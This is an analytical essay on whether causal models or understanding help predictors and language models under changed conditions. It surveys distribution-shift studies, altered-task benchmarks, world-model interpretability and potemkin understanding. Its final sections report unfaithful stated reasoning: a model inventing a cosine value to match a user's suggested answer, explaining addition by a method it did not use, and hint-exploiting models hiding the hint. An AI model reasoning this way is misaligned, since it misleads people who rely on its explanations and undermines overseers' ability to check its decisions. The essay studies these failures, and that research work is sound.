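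Suppose a hospital wants to predict which pneumonia patients have a severe infection. Half its patients are over 70, and 70% of these have a severe infection, compared with 30% of the younger ones. Staff can't tell how severe an infection is when a patient arrives, but ambulances bring in 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the others. Age is a cause of severity, while arriving by ambulance is only a proxy for the unrecorded severity.

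A predictor based only on age predicts a severe infection for older patients and is right 70% of the time. A predictor that uses both age and arrival by ambulance should predict a severe infection only for patients who arrive by ambulance, whatever their age. For a younger patient who arrives by ambulance, the odds are 3:7 from age times 9:1 from the ambulance, or 27:7 in favour of a severe infection. For an older patient who walks in, the odds are 27:7 against. This predictor is right 90% of the time.

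| Invented hospitals | Age only | Age and ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the predictors were trained | 70% | 90% |
| Mild shift: ambulances bring 80% of severe cases and 20% of others | 70% | 80% |
| Severe shift: everybody comes by ambulance | 70% | 50% |
| Few people are vaccinated: severe infection in 80% of older and 60% of younger patients | 60% | 90% |

Under the mild shift, the proxy loses 10 points but still predicts better than the cause. Under the severe shift, the predictor classifies every patient as severe and is right only half the time. The proxy is worth using if it is right in more than 70% of cases. In the hospital with few vaccinated patients, an unrecorded cause has changed how age relates to severity, so the causal predictor loses accuracy while the other predictor loses none.

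Nastl and Hardt found much the same in data they generated themselves. They trained predictors on 1,000 cases and increased the shift in small steps. Causal features predicted better only when the shift was strong and affected the anti-causal features alone.

The comparison also depends on whether accuracy is averaged or measured in the worst domain. If nine of ten new hospitals have the mild shift and one has the severe shift, the predictor with the ambulance averages 77% and the one without it 70%. In the worst hospital, the figures are 50% and 70%. Nastl and Hardt measured average accuracy across each new domain, and for diabetes that domain pooled several racial groups. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), which scored the worst domain separately, got a result more favourable to causes. It proposed a training method that separates causal from anti-causal relationships,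 and reported that the method only matched its rivals on average across real datasets but beat all of them in the worst domain. Someone choosing a system for unfamiliar cases may care more about the worst domain, although the average is the better guide when failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

Errors in judging which features are causal probably explain little. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. A subset clearly beat the full set only for the student answers. All the better subsets for that task lacked the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, which is one of the clearest causes in the study. They could not explain this.

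Letting algorithms find the causes did not help either. The PC algorithm, a standard method that looks for causes through patterns of statistical independence, returned any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause, though this is more plausibly a result of being unemployed. This is consistent with the theorem that records alone rarely determine what causes what.

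A more serious limit is that no task involved acting on the predictions, which was the danger in the pneumonia case. Predicting diabetes among people of another race is still a question about association, in a different population. The study therefore provides little evidence about intervention questions, and Nastl and Hardt name the pneumonia data as a task where causal methods might be useful.

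Their other candidate is a set of intensive care records from 2001 onwards. Other researchers trained models on the first two years and tested them on later ones. When the hospital replaced its record system in 2008, models that used raw measurements became much less accurate, while models that used broader clinical concepts, in which experts had grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity, held up well. If those concepts track real causes, this supports causal modelling. But grouping may have helped simply because it smoothed over changes in how staff recorded things.

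### The hidden causes explanation

Reddy and colleagues accept the finding and offer a causal explanation. They argue that most datasets lack some variable that affects both the recorded features and the outcome, and that this variable differs from place to place. The recorded causes therefore don't predict the outcome in the same way everywhere, as in the hospital where few people are vaccinated. Non-causal features help because they carry information about the missing variable.

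The problem shows up in a test with generated data. In every environment, the outcome rises with the recorded feature, but a hidden variable has a different average in each. In a regression on the pooled data, the outcome appears to fall as the feature rises. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's average and spread, corrects the direction. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improves predictions further, and a model given the hidden variable itself predicts best.

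The central theorem describes how much a prediction Ŷ reveals about the outcome Y. It covers cases where a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and where the features either cause the outcome or result from it. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

Here I is mutual information (how much one variable tells us about another), φ(X) is what the model extracts from the features, and E is the environment. The first term on the right is how much φ(X) tells us about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the part that the prediction fails to use. A good predictor should therefore learn how features and outcome are related in each environment, and searching for the one relationship that holds everywhere may discard useful information.

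The evidence that real datasets have this structure is weaker. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden causes from measured differences between domains, most importantly how far the link between features and outcome changes, I(Y; E | X). They report values of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, which is impossible because a yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information. Applying the chain rule of information theory to their other three measures gives values between about 0.02 and 0.42. These are above zero, so the link does seem to change, but by much less than they reported.

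The link between the features and the outcome can also change without a hidden common cause. For example, states have different rules on who may receive food stamps, and a rule can change who gets them without affecting the recorded features. The slides from a 2026 conference talk, *When Shifts Happen*, repeat the accuracy figures for the feature sets and add no independent test.

If the explanation is right, it supports a modest version of the causal argument, in which knowing all the causes is best but knowing only a few can be worse than knowing none and relying on good proxies. This agrees with Richens and Everitt's theorems, which guarantee good decisions only from a model that contains every common cause.

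### Training a predictor to ignore non-causal cues

Choosing columns by hand is the simplest way to build a predictor on causes. Researchers have also tried to make the training process find the stable relationships by itself. The best-known method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), dates from 2019. It splits a predictor into a part φ that extracts information from the features and a part f that turns this into an answer. It then minimises the total error over all training environments,

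Σ_e R^e(f ∘ φ), on condition that f is the best possible final step in every environment at once,

where R^e is the error in environment e. A related method, risk extrapolation, adds a penalty for uneven performance across the environments.

In the invented example, suppose IRM trains on the first two hospitals in the table. Patients who arrive by ambulance have a severe infection 90% of the time in one and 80% of the time in the other, so no single way of using ambulance arrival is best in both. Age has the same relationship to infection in both. IRM would therefore drop ambulance arrival and keep age. It would then hold up in the town where everybody comes by ambulance, but perform 10 to 20 points worse in the hospitals it trained on. If ambulance arrival had been equally informative in every training hospital, IRM would not have dropped it and would have failed in that town too.

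Counterfactual invariance is a stricter requirement. A predictor meets it for a given cue if its answer about a case would have been the same had that cue been different. Designers can work toward this by changing the cue in the training examples while keeping the correct answers, but they have to know which cues should not matter. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) tested a cruder intervention on text, replacing with noise the words that people had not marked as reasons for the correct label. In one test, accuracy fell by about 10% on familiar data and rose by 1.5% on data from elsewhere. In another, accuracy fell on both, by 6.2% on familiar data and by 2.3% to 5.5% on data from elsewhere.

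Invariance methods did poorly in early tests. By 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had compared such methods on images and found that none consistently beat standard training, which minimises the average error over all the data. Nastl and Hardt ran five causal methods on the eight tasks with more than one training domain, and none improved on standard training with the arguably causal features. *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), the first version of their paper, reports that IRM limited the drop in accuracy exceptionally well in only one of the eight tasks. It also cites a 2023 comparison by Gardner and colleagues, in which such methods reduced the drop only by lowering accuracy in the old domain.

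In the rerun by Reddy and colleagues, IRM averaged 64.9% in the new domains with all features, 12 points below XGBoost. The comparison is harsher on IRM than it should be because the rerun did no tuning, and IRM depends on a penalty whose strength someone has to choose.

Some results do favor causal methods. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives an example in which a model without causal constraints made smaller errors than a constrained model on familiar data, but larger errors once the correlations between the features changed. Nastl and Hardt also mention promising results from 2024 on photographs, including pictures of wild animals. They argue that supporters of causal methods now have to provide real benchmarks on which those methods succeed. This seems fair for prediction on tabular data, but few tabular benchmarks contain the severe shifts for which the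 methods were designed.

### The case for broad data

A simpler explanation of why ordinary training does so well relies on the variety of the training data rather than on causes. On this view, predictors fail in new places because their training data covered too few kinds of cases, and the remedy is to collect data so varied that hardly anything is new.

Nastl and Hardt give a short mathematical argument for this view. Suppose two domains contain the same kinds of case in different proportions, and the chance of the outcome within each kind is the same in both. The best yes-or-no prediction for each kind is then also the same, so the best possible predictor in one domain is the best possible in the other. For example, one city may have three times as many asthmatics as another, but this does not change the right prediction for any of them. A predictor that comes close to the best possible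 on data from one city can therefore do well in the other without causal knowledge.

If the chance of the outcome varies between places, broad data can include those places, along with features that tell them apart. Records from hospitals with and without intensive care would show that pneumonia is dangerous for asthmatics where nobody treats them aggressively. Varied data also makes a model less likely to rely on shortcuts, because a cue that works in one hospital and fails in the next is a poor predictor across the combined records. The theorem by Reddy and colleagues supports this, since it favours learning the relationship in each environment.

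XGBoost's 8-point drop is not strong evidence against this view, because the researchers created the new domains by leaving whole groups out of the training data. The insurance task, for example, has nearly six million records, but its training data include no one with a disability. Anyone who wanted a good predictor for disabled people would train it on data that included them.

A harder problem is the number of possible cases. Even if each of the 46 features in Caruana's pneumonia data could take only two values, there would be about 70 trillion combinations, far more than the 14,199 patients could cover. Most combinations never occur, and a predictor can fill some of the gaps by ignoring features that seem irrelevant. But this assumes that those features make no difference, which can't be confirmed from data in which they never varied in the relevant way.

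Broad training data is also not enough when the deciding variable is missing. If no hospital records who received intensive care, and nothing else distinguishes the hospitals that provide it, two asthmatics with identical entries can face very different risks. Data from more hospitals would only give a more precise estimate of their average risk. Reddy and colleagues argue that no finite set of features fully removes this ambiguity. Collecting a useful new feature may therefore help more than collecting another million records.

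Past records cannot include changes that happen later, such as the new record system of 2008. The predictor itself causes some of these changes, as when a hospital begins to send asthmatics home because of a model's predictions.

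## Language models when familiar conditions are altered

Developers train language models on a large share of the text on the internet, so these models are the best test of the idea that broad training data can leave hardly any situation new to a system. If the idea is right, the models should cope when the conditions of a familiar task change. To check this, researchers take a task that a model does well, change one rule while keeping the difficulty as similar as they can, and measure how far the score falls. The score should fall little if the model learned the general procedure, and a lot if it relied on stored answers or on habits tied to the usual rule.

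### Adding in base 9

Addition in base 9 uses the same method as ordinary base 10 addition, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 35 + 48, for example, the right-hand column adds up to thirteen. In base 10, one writes 3 and carries 1, which gives 83. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four left over, so one writes 4 and carries 1, which gives 84.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, two-digit sums in several bases. It got every sum right in base 10 and 23.4% right in base 9. The researchers also asked it which number comes after a given number in base 9, to check that it understood the changed rule. It answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding the instructions explains only a small part of the drop.

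| GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prompt to reason | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Told to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these probably appear more often in the training data. Wu and colleagues take the higher scores in those bases as a sign of something like memorisation.

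The researchers altered ten other tasks in the same way. GPT-4, told to think step by step, correctly worked out the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% in an invented version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. When the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. Its accuracy at drawing conclusions from premises fell less, from 98.8% when the premises were more realistic to 82.7% when they contradicted common sense.

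Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the altered ones too, so the researchers advise against discounting ordinary tests. One exception was a task about locating objects from compass directions. GPT-4 scored 98% under the usual directions and 9% when the researchers turned the compass by 180 degrees, while PaLM-2, a Google model, scored 84% and 91%. Someone choosing between the two by their ordinary scores would have picked GPT-4, even though it did far worse when the directions changed.

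In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from a popular set of school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original questions was near the high end of the range of scores on the new versions, which may mean that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's drop on the new versions was negligible, however, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that current models only imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. All the leading models did substantially worse, with drops of up to 65%, when a question contained a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as a remark in a counting problem that some of the apples are small.

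### Reasoning models and stock answers

Most of the models in those two studies wrote out only brief reasoning. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The longer reasoning should help with altered tasks, because it lets a model apply an unfamiliar rule one step at a time.

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on elementary school problems with slightly changed conditions. A model can fail such problems by matching the wording to a familiar puzzle. For instance, a farmer normally needs seven crossings to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but only one if the boat has room for all three. A model that matches the wording to the usual puzzle will still answer seven. The scores of the strongest reasoning models the paper tested, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's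 o3-mini-high, often fell by more than 60%, and long thinking did not seem to help. Some of the drop may come from models treating the changed condition as a typing error and solving the problem the user seemed to intend. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and also found that they gave stock solutions that no longer fitted.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, does not stop models from doing worse when familiar conditions are altered. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained this way scored 74.8% on a balanced test and 41.2% on one whose rules contradicted the facts. An even smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

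*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) comes closer to explaining the drops. It gave models the written rules of a programming language and asked them what programs would do. One alteration replaced the keywords with unfamiliar symbols. Another swapped the meanings of familiar keywords, as if a plus sign now meant "subtract". Both require a model to rely on the written rules, but swapping meanings caused far larger drops, so much of the difficulty seems to come from old associations that interfere with the new rule. Having the rules helped reasoning models a good deal, but other models often did worse with them.

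These figures describe models that developers have since replaced several times, so they may overstate the problem today. The results from 2026 are harder to compare. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires, but it tested them with extended reasoning switched off. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models open-ended what-if questions with long chains of consequences. All were far from perfect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and second for both the coherence of their causal reasoning and their coverage of relevant outcomes. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where mechanisms are more stable. On scenarios that mixed several fields, some answers covered the relevant outcomes without a coherent chain of causes leading to them.

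### Games without instructions

An altered task still resembles the original, and developers can add altered versions to the next round of training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, avoids the first problem by using games that are new to the player. The games come without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what each move does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, and AI systems are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. The best AI system in the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. The foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on 3 September.

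The foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also gives Astra a score of 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair way to compare models. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can take into account at any moment. The 37-point gap shows how much the same model's performance can depend on keeping track of what has happened so far.

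This rise makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen, but the scores don't show how a system represents the rules it finds. Developers also know the format and can train on similar games, so the benchmark probably becomes less novel each year even if the test games stay hidden. The most important limit for the argument about trust is that the player can try a move and see what happens, while Richens and Everitt's doctor on a new ward can't experiment on her patients this way. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a system can learn new rules by trial, but much weaker evidence that it can foresee the effects of an action it has never been able to try.

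### The Manhattan taxi study

A falling score doesn't show what went wrong. The cause is easier to look for in a small artificial world, where researchers know everything the model was supposed to learn. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Starting from taxi records, they generated millions of routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-east, east". They then trained models that never saw a map to predict the next direction.

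One model was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. All three did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, meaning that a street ran in that direction from the taxi's position. For pairs of origins and destinations they had not seen in training, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal states in more than 90% of cases.

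Vafa and colleagues then applied stricter tests. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations. The random-walk model failed to treat such routes alike about half the time, and the other two did much worse. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To see whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

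Finally, they forced the taxis into detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with the legal turn that it ranked lowest.

| Share of valid routes, by how often researchers forced a turn | Never | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on shortest routes with altered street lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

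The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the true street map, and that this made them fragile.

### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the internals of the random-walk model. They computed a pattern for each intersection by averaging the model's internal state over the moments when the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these patterns to identify the taxi's position on new rides at least 90% of the time.

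A pattern that researchers can read in a model may not affect what the model does, so they edited the model's state to check. They removed the pattern for the taxi's actual position and added the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then made the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they added the pattern for a random intersection. To test how the model represents streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the model a move and looked at which other pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They found a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. Without it, the model's moves stayed legal but it was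 much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The errors came from the way the model kept track of its position. It represents each of more than 4,500 intersections as a pattern in the same small part of its internal state, so the patterns overlap. Usually the pattern for the current intersection stands out. When it is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection stronger, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. Many of these mix-ups do not lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

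The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments made up 0.1% of rides like those used for training and 5.4% of the test that produced the tangled map. Destinations in that test were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. Forced turns caused similar trouble. A single forced turn disturbed the model's internal state no more than an ordinary turn, but many of them led to long, unusual rides with the destination still far off.

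Beckmann and colleagues confirmed their diagnosis by adding the correct position pattern after every move. In the test behind the tangled map, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their version of the detour test, successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either a weak representation of position does not explain every failure or the repair was too crude. The repair also required researchers to know where the taxi was, so it can't be used in a domain where nobody has the true map.

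The diagnosis does not show that all three of Vafa and colleagues' models had good maps. In the two trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with the same reliability. Vafa and colleagues had read the position in these models far more successfully in another way, so the size of the gap depends on the method. Still, both models represented streets weakly and their performance collapsed after a few detours, which suggests that their maps were poor. Random walks probably produced a better map because they took the taxi through a much wider variety of situations. Smaller models trained on random walks did not have better maps than the large one, but they lost track of their position less often and handled detours better, at 77.5% for one of them.

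### When a good model fails to guide the answer

The taxi study shows that having a good causal model does not guarantee good judgment under changed conditions. Richens and Everitt's third theorem states that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good decision, but a system still has to apply the model to the right case. On the pneumonia ward, a system could correctly represent why asthmatics survive and still give bad advice because it lost track of whether this patient had received intensive care late in a long and unusual record.

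Queloz and Beckmann describe other ways a model with the right mechanism can give the wrong answer. The mechanism may stay inactive, or other mechanisms may outweigh it. For example, some language models contain a mechanism that correctly judges from an argument's form whether it is valid, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the content is can override it when a valid argument has odd premises. In another case, models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A model may also have too little time to reason, which giving it more time can fix.

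Queloz and Beckmann separate the depth of a system's understanding, which is how accurate and general its internal mechanisms are, from its hold, which is how strongly that understanding controls the system's behaviour. Either shallow understanding or a weak hold can cause a wrong answer on an altered task, so the error alone doesn't show which is responsible. The distinction matters to developers because shallow understanding calls for more basic training, while a weak hold may need only further training in using the understanding the system already has. It matters less to a doctor deciding whether to follow the system's advice, since wrong advice can harm the patient whatever its cause.

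The evidence for this distinction comes mostly from small models. The taxi's world also has a fixed number of places and completely predictable moves, and Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a system would need in more complicated settings.

### Is it only a lack of practice?

People raised on base 10 are also slow and make mistakes when adding in base 9, but nobody concludes that they don't understand addition. People also give stock answers to altered questions. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although the ark was Noah's. On this view, a drop in performance on altered tasks shows that a system lacks practice, but is weak evidence about whether it understands.

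Several results support the view that language models can have the right method but lack practice in using it under unfamiliar conditions. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4%. So few examples could hardly have taught it addition from scratch, so it must already have had most of the method. Its better scores in the bases that programmers use also point to practice. The taxi model went wrong mainly in situations that were very rare in its training, although its map was sound.

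Wu and colleagues reply that people may do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is short, but not necessarily when they have plenty of time to reason and revise. This is a hypothesis, as they did not test people. If it is right, reasoning models should recover much of the loss because they have extra time. Long thinking did not seem to help them on the altered school problems, though it may help newer models. The test with programming rules is also evidence against a simple lack of practice, because the models had practised with neither the unfamiliar symbols nor the exchanged meanings, yet the exchanged meanings hurt their performance far more. But old habits interfere with people too, who are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. To show whether models are unusually rigid, a study would have to give people and models the same altered tasks and enough time.

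Even if lack of practice explains the whole drop, the drop is still a problem for the argument that understanding justifies trust in novel situations, because a system has had no practice in those situations. The comparison with people also leaves out that a person adding in base 9 usually notices the difficulty, slows down and may ask for the work to be checked. A model's stock answer to an altered puzzle can look just like a correct answer to the familiar one, leaving anyone who relies on it without such a warning.

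## What a good explanation shows about performance

Testing a system's judgement under changed conditions is slow and sometimes dangerous, but anyone can ask the system for an explanation. If good explanations came only from systems that judge well, people could skip much of the testing. A doctor who hears a trainee explain clearly why asthmatics survive pneumonia will usually trust the trainee with the next asthmatic, and that trust is usually justified. She has less reason to expect a language model's treatment decisions to match its explanation.

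### Why the inference mostly works for people

People who can explain a task can usually also do it and spot mistakes in it. According to Queloz and Beckmann, this is because the principles people cite when they explain a task normally also guide them when they do it. Teachers therefore treat a pupil's explanation as evidence that the pupil can solve new problems.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a few questions are enough to test whether someone understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and each way is consistent. Somebody who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A correct definition therefore rules out most of the mistakes people make in practice.

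In their notation, an interpretation f labels every possible definition or example of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following is true:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A well-designed exam contains a keystone, a set of questions that a person can answer correctly in full only if they understand the concept. This guarantee may not hold for a language model, which might interpret the concept in a way no person would, answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

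### Models that define a concept and misapply it

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique (such as analogy), game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and the psychology of bias (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether given examples fitted the concept, write an example under stated constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

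GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then wrote "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out" when completing a poem in that scheme. When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

Mancoridis and colleagues report errors in judging examples on a scale where 1 means guessing. The table shows half of each score, which is the share of wrong answers, so guessing would give 50%.

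| Errors on concepts the model had defined correctly | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

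Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements about examples as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

The comparison with people is the weak point. To argue that the tasks are not too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues show failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for rhymes but less so for the psychological biases, where models had to judge posts from an online forum. Students who can define the sunk cost fallacy probably also miss it in a rambling personal story. Without error rates for people, it is hard to say how much of the 27.5% is specific to machines.

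A separate test checked the models' consistency by having each one write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then classify its own text in a fresh query. The two answers conflicted in 11% of cases on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues take these conflicts as a sign that the failures come from conflicting notions of the same concept. This does not seem to fit DeepSeek-R1, which wrote bad examples 39% of the time yet rarely gave conflicting answers. That looks more like the stable misconception of a person who misunderstands what a haiku is, except that DeepSeek-R1 had given the right definition.

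In another test, the models answered exam questions, wrote related questions, answered those and graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases, and in 33% for o3-mini. Claude once correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The test counts every such mistake as a misunderstanding of the concept, which seems too strict.

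These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may well do better. But the results show that a language model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it, even in ordinary textbook cases.

### The addition that Claude described and the one it did

An explanation can also describe a sound method that the system did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, used it to trace which internal representations influenced which others, and checked the result by altering those representations in the real model.

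When Claude added 36 and 59, it followed two routes at once. One roughly estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through training that adjusted its internals until its answers were right, so nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

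The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to predict where errors will occur. According to Claude's explanation, it should go wrong when it forgets a carry, so sums without a carry should be safe. The method it actually used should go wrong when the rough estimate is too far off, which could happen even in a sum with no carry. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 89 would have led to 85 instead of 95, because 85 is the nearest number ending in 5.

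Claude's method of addition, which it could not describe, was also useful in more settings than one would expect from its explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found that the representation for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in academic citations. For volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the representation for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

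### How often stated reasoning names the real cause

Many developers hope to catch bad decisions by reading the reasoning that models write before answering. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes the factors that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues show how an explanation can mislead. They asked Claude for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude could not compute the cosine in its head, so it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. When they did the same with the square root of 64, which Claude can compute, it always answered 8.

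Researchers commonly measure this on a larger scale by inserting a hint, such as the user's opinion, into a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of training predicted this share better than model size did. When the hint was the user's opinion, the reasoning mentioned it only 53.9% of the time.

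These rates are mostly higher than the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 that Anthropic researchers found in an earlier test, which Young cites. They also found that a model rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Such training could plausibly teach models to take shortcuts, so their stated reasoning may be least informative when they rely on shortcuts, which is when people most need it.

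The exact figures are uncertain. Young reports that three automatic methods of deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers they showed to users. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the admission, but short answers may simply leave out most of the reasoning, and a keyword count does not show which explanation is right. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint decided it.

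### A diagnosis that ran through the disease

A model's explanation can also match the mechanism behind its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude answered visual disturbances, and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, and Claude explained that the case strongly suggested this condition.

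The tracing suggested that Claude reached those answers through the diagnosis, rather than picking them because they often appear in texts near words like "pregnant" and "headache" and adding the diagnosis afterwards. The patient's details activated internal representations of preeclampsia, although the question never mentioned the disease. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia representations then activated others for further symptoms of the disease. Representations of a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were also active.

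The researchers then suppressed the representations of preeclampsia. The representations of its symptoms weakened, and Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. The answer therefore depended on an internal step corresponding to preeclampsia, and Claude's explanation named that step.

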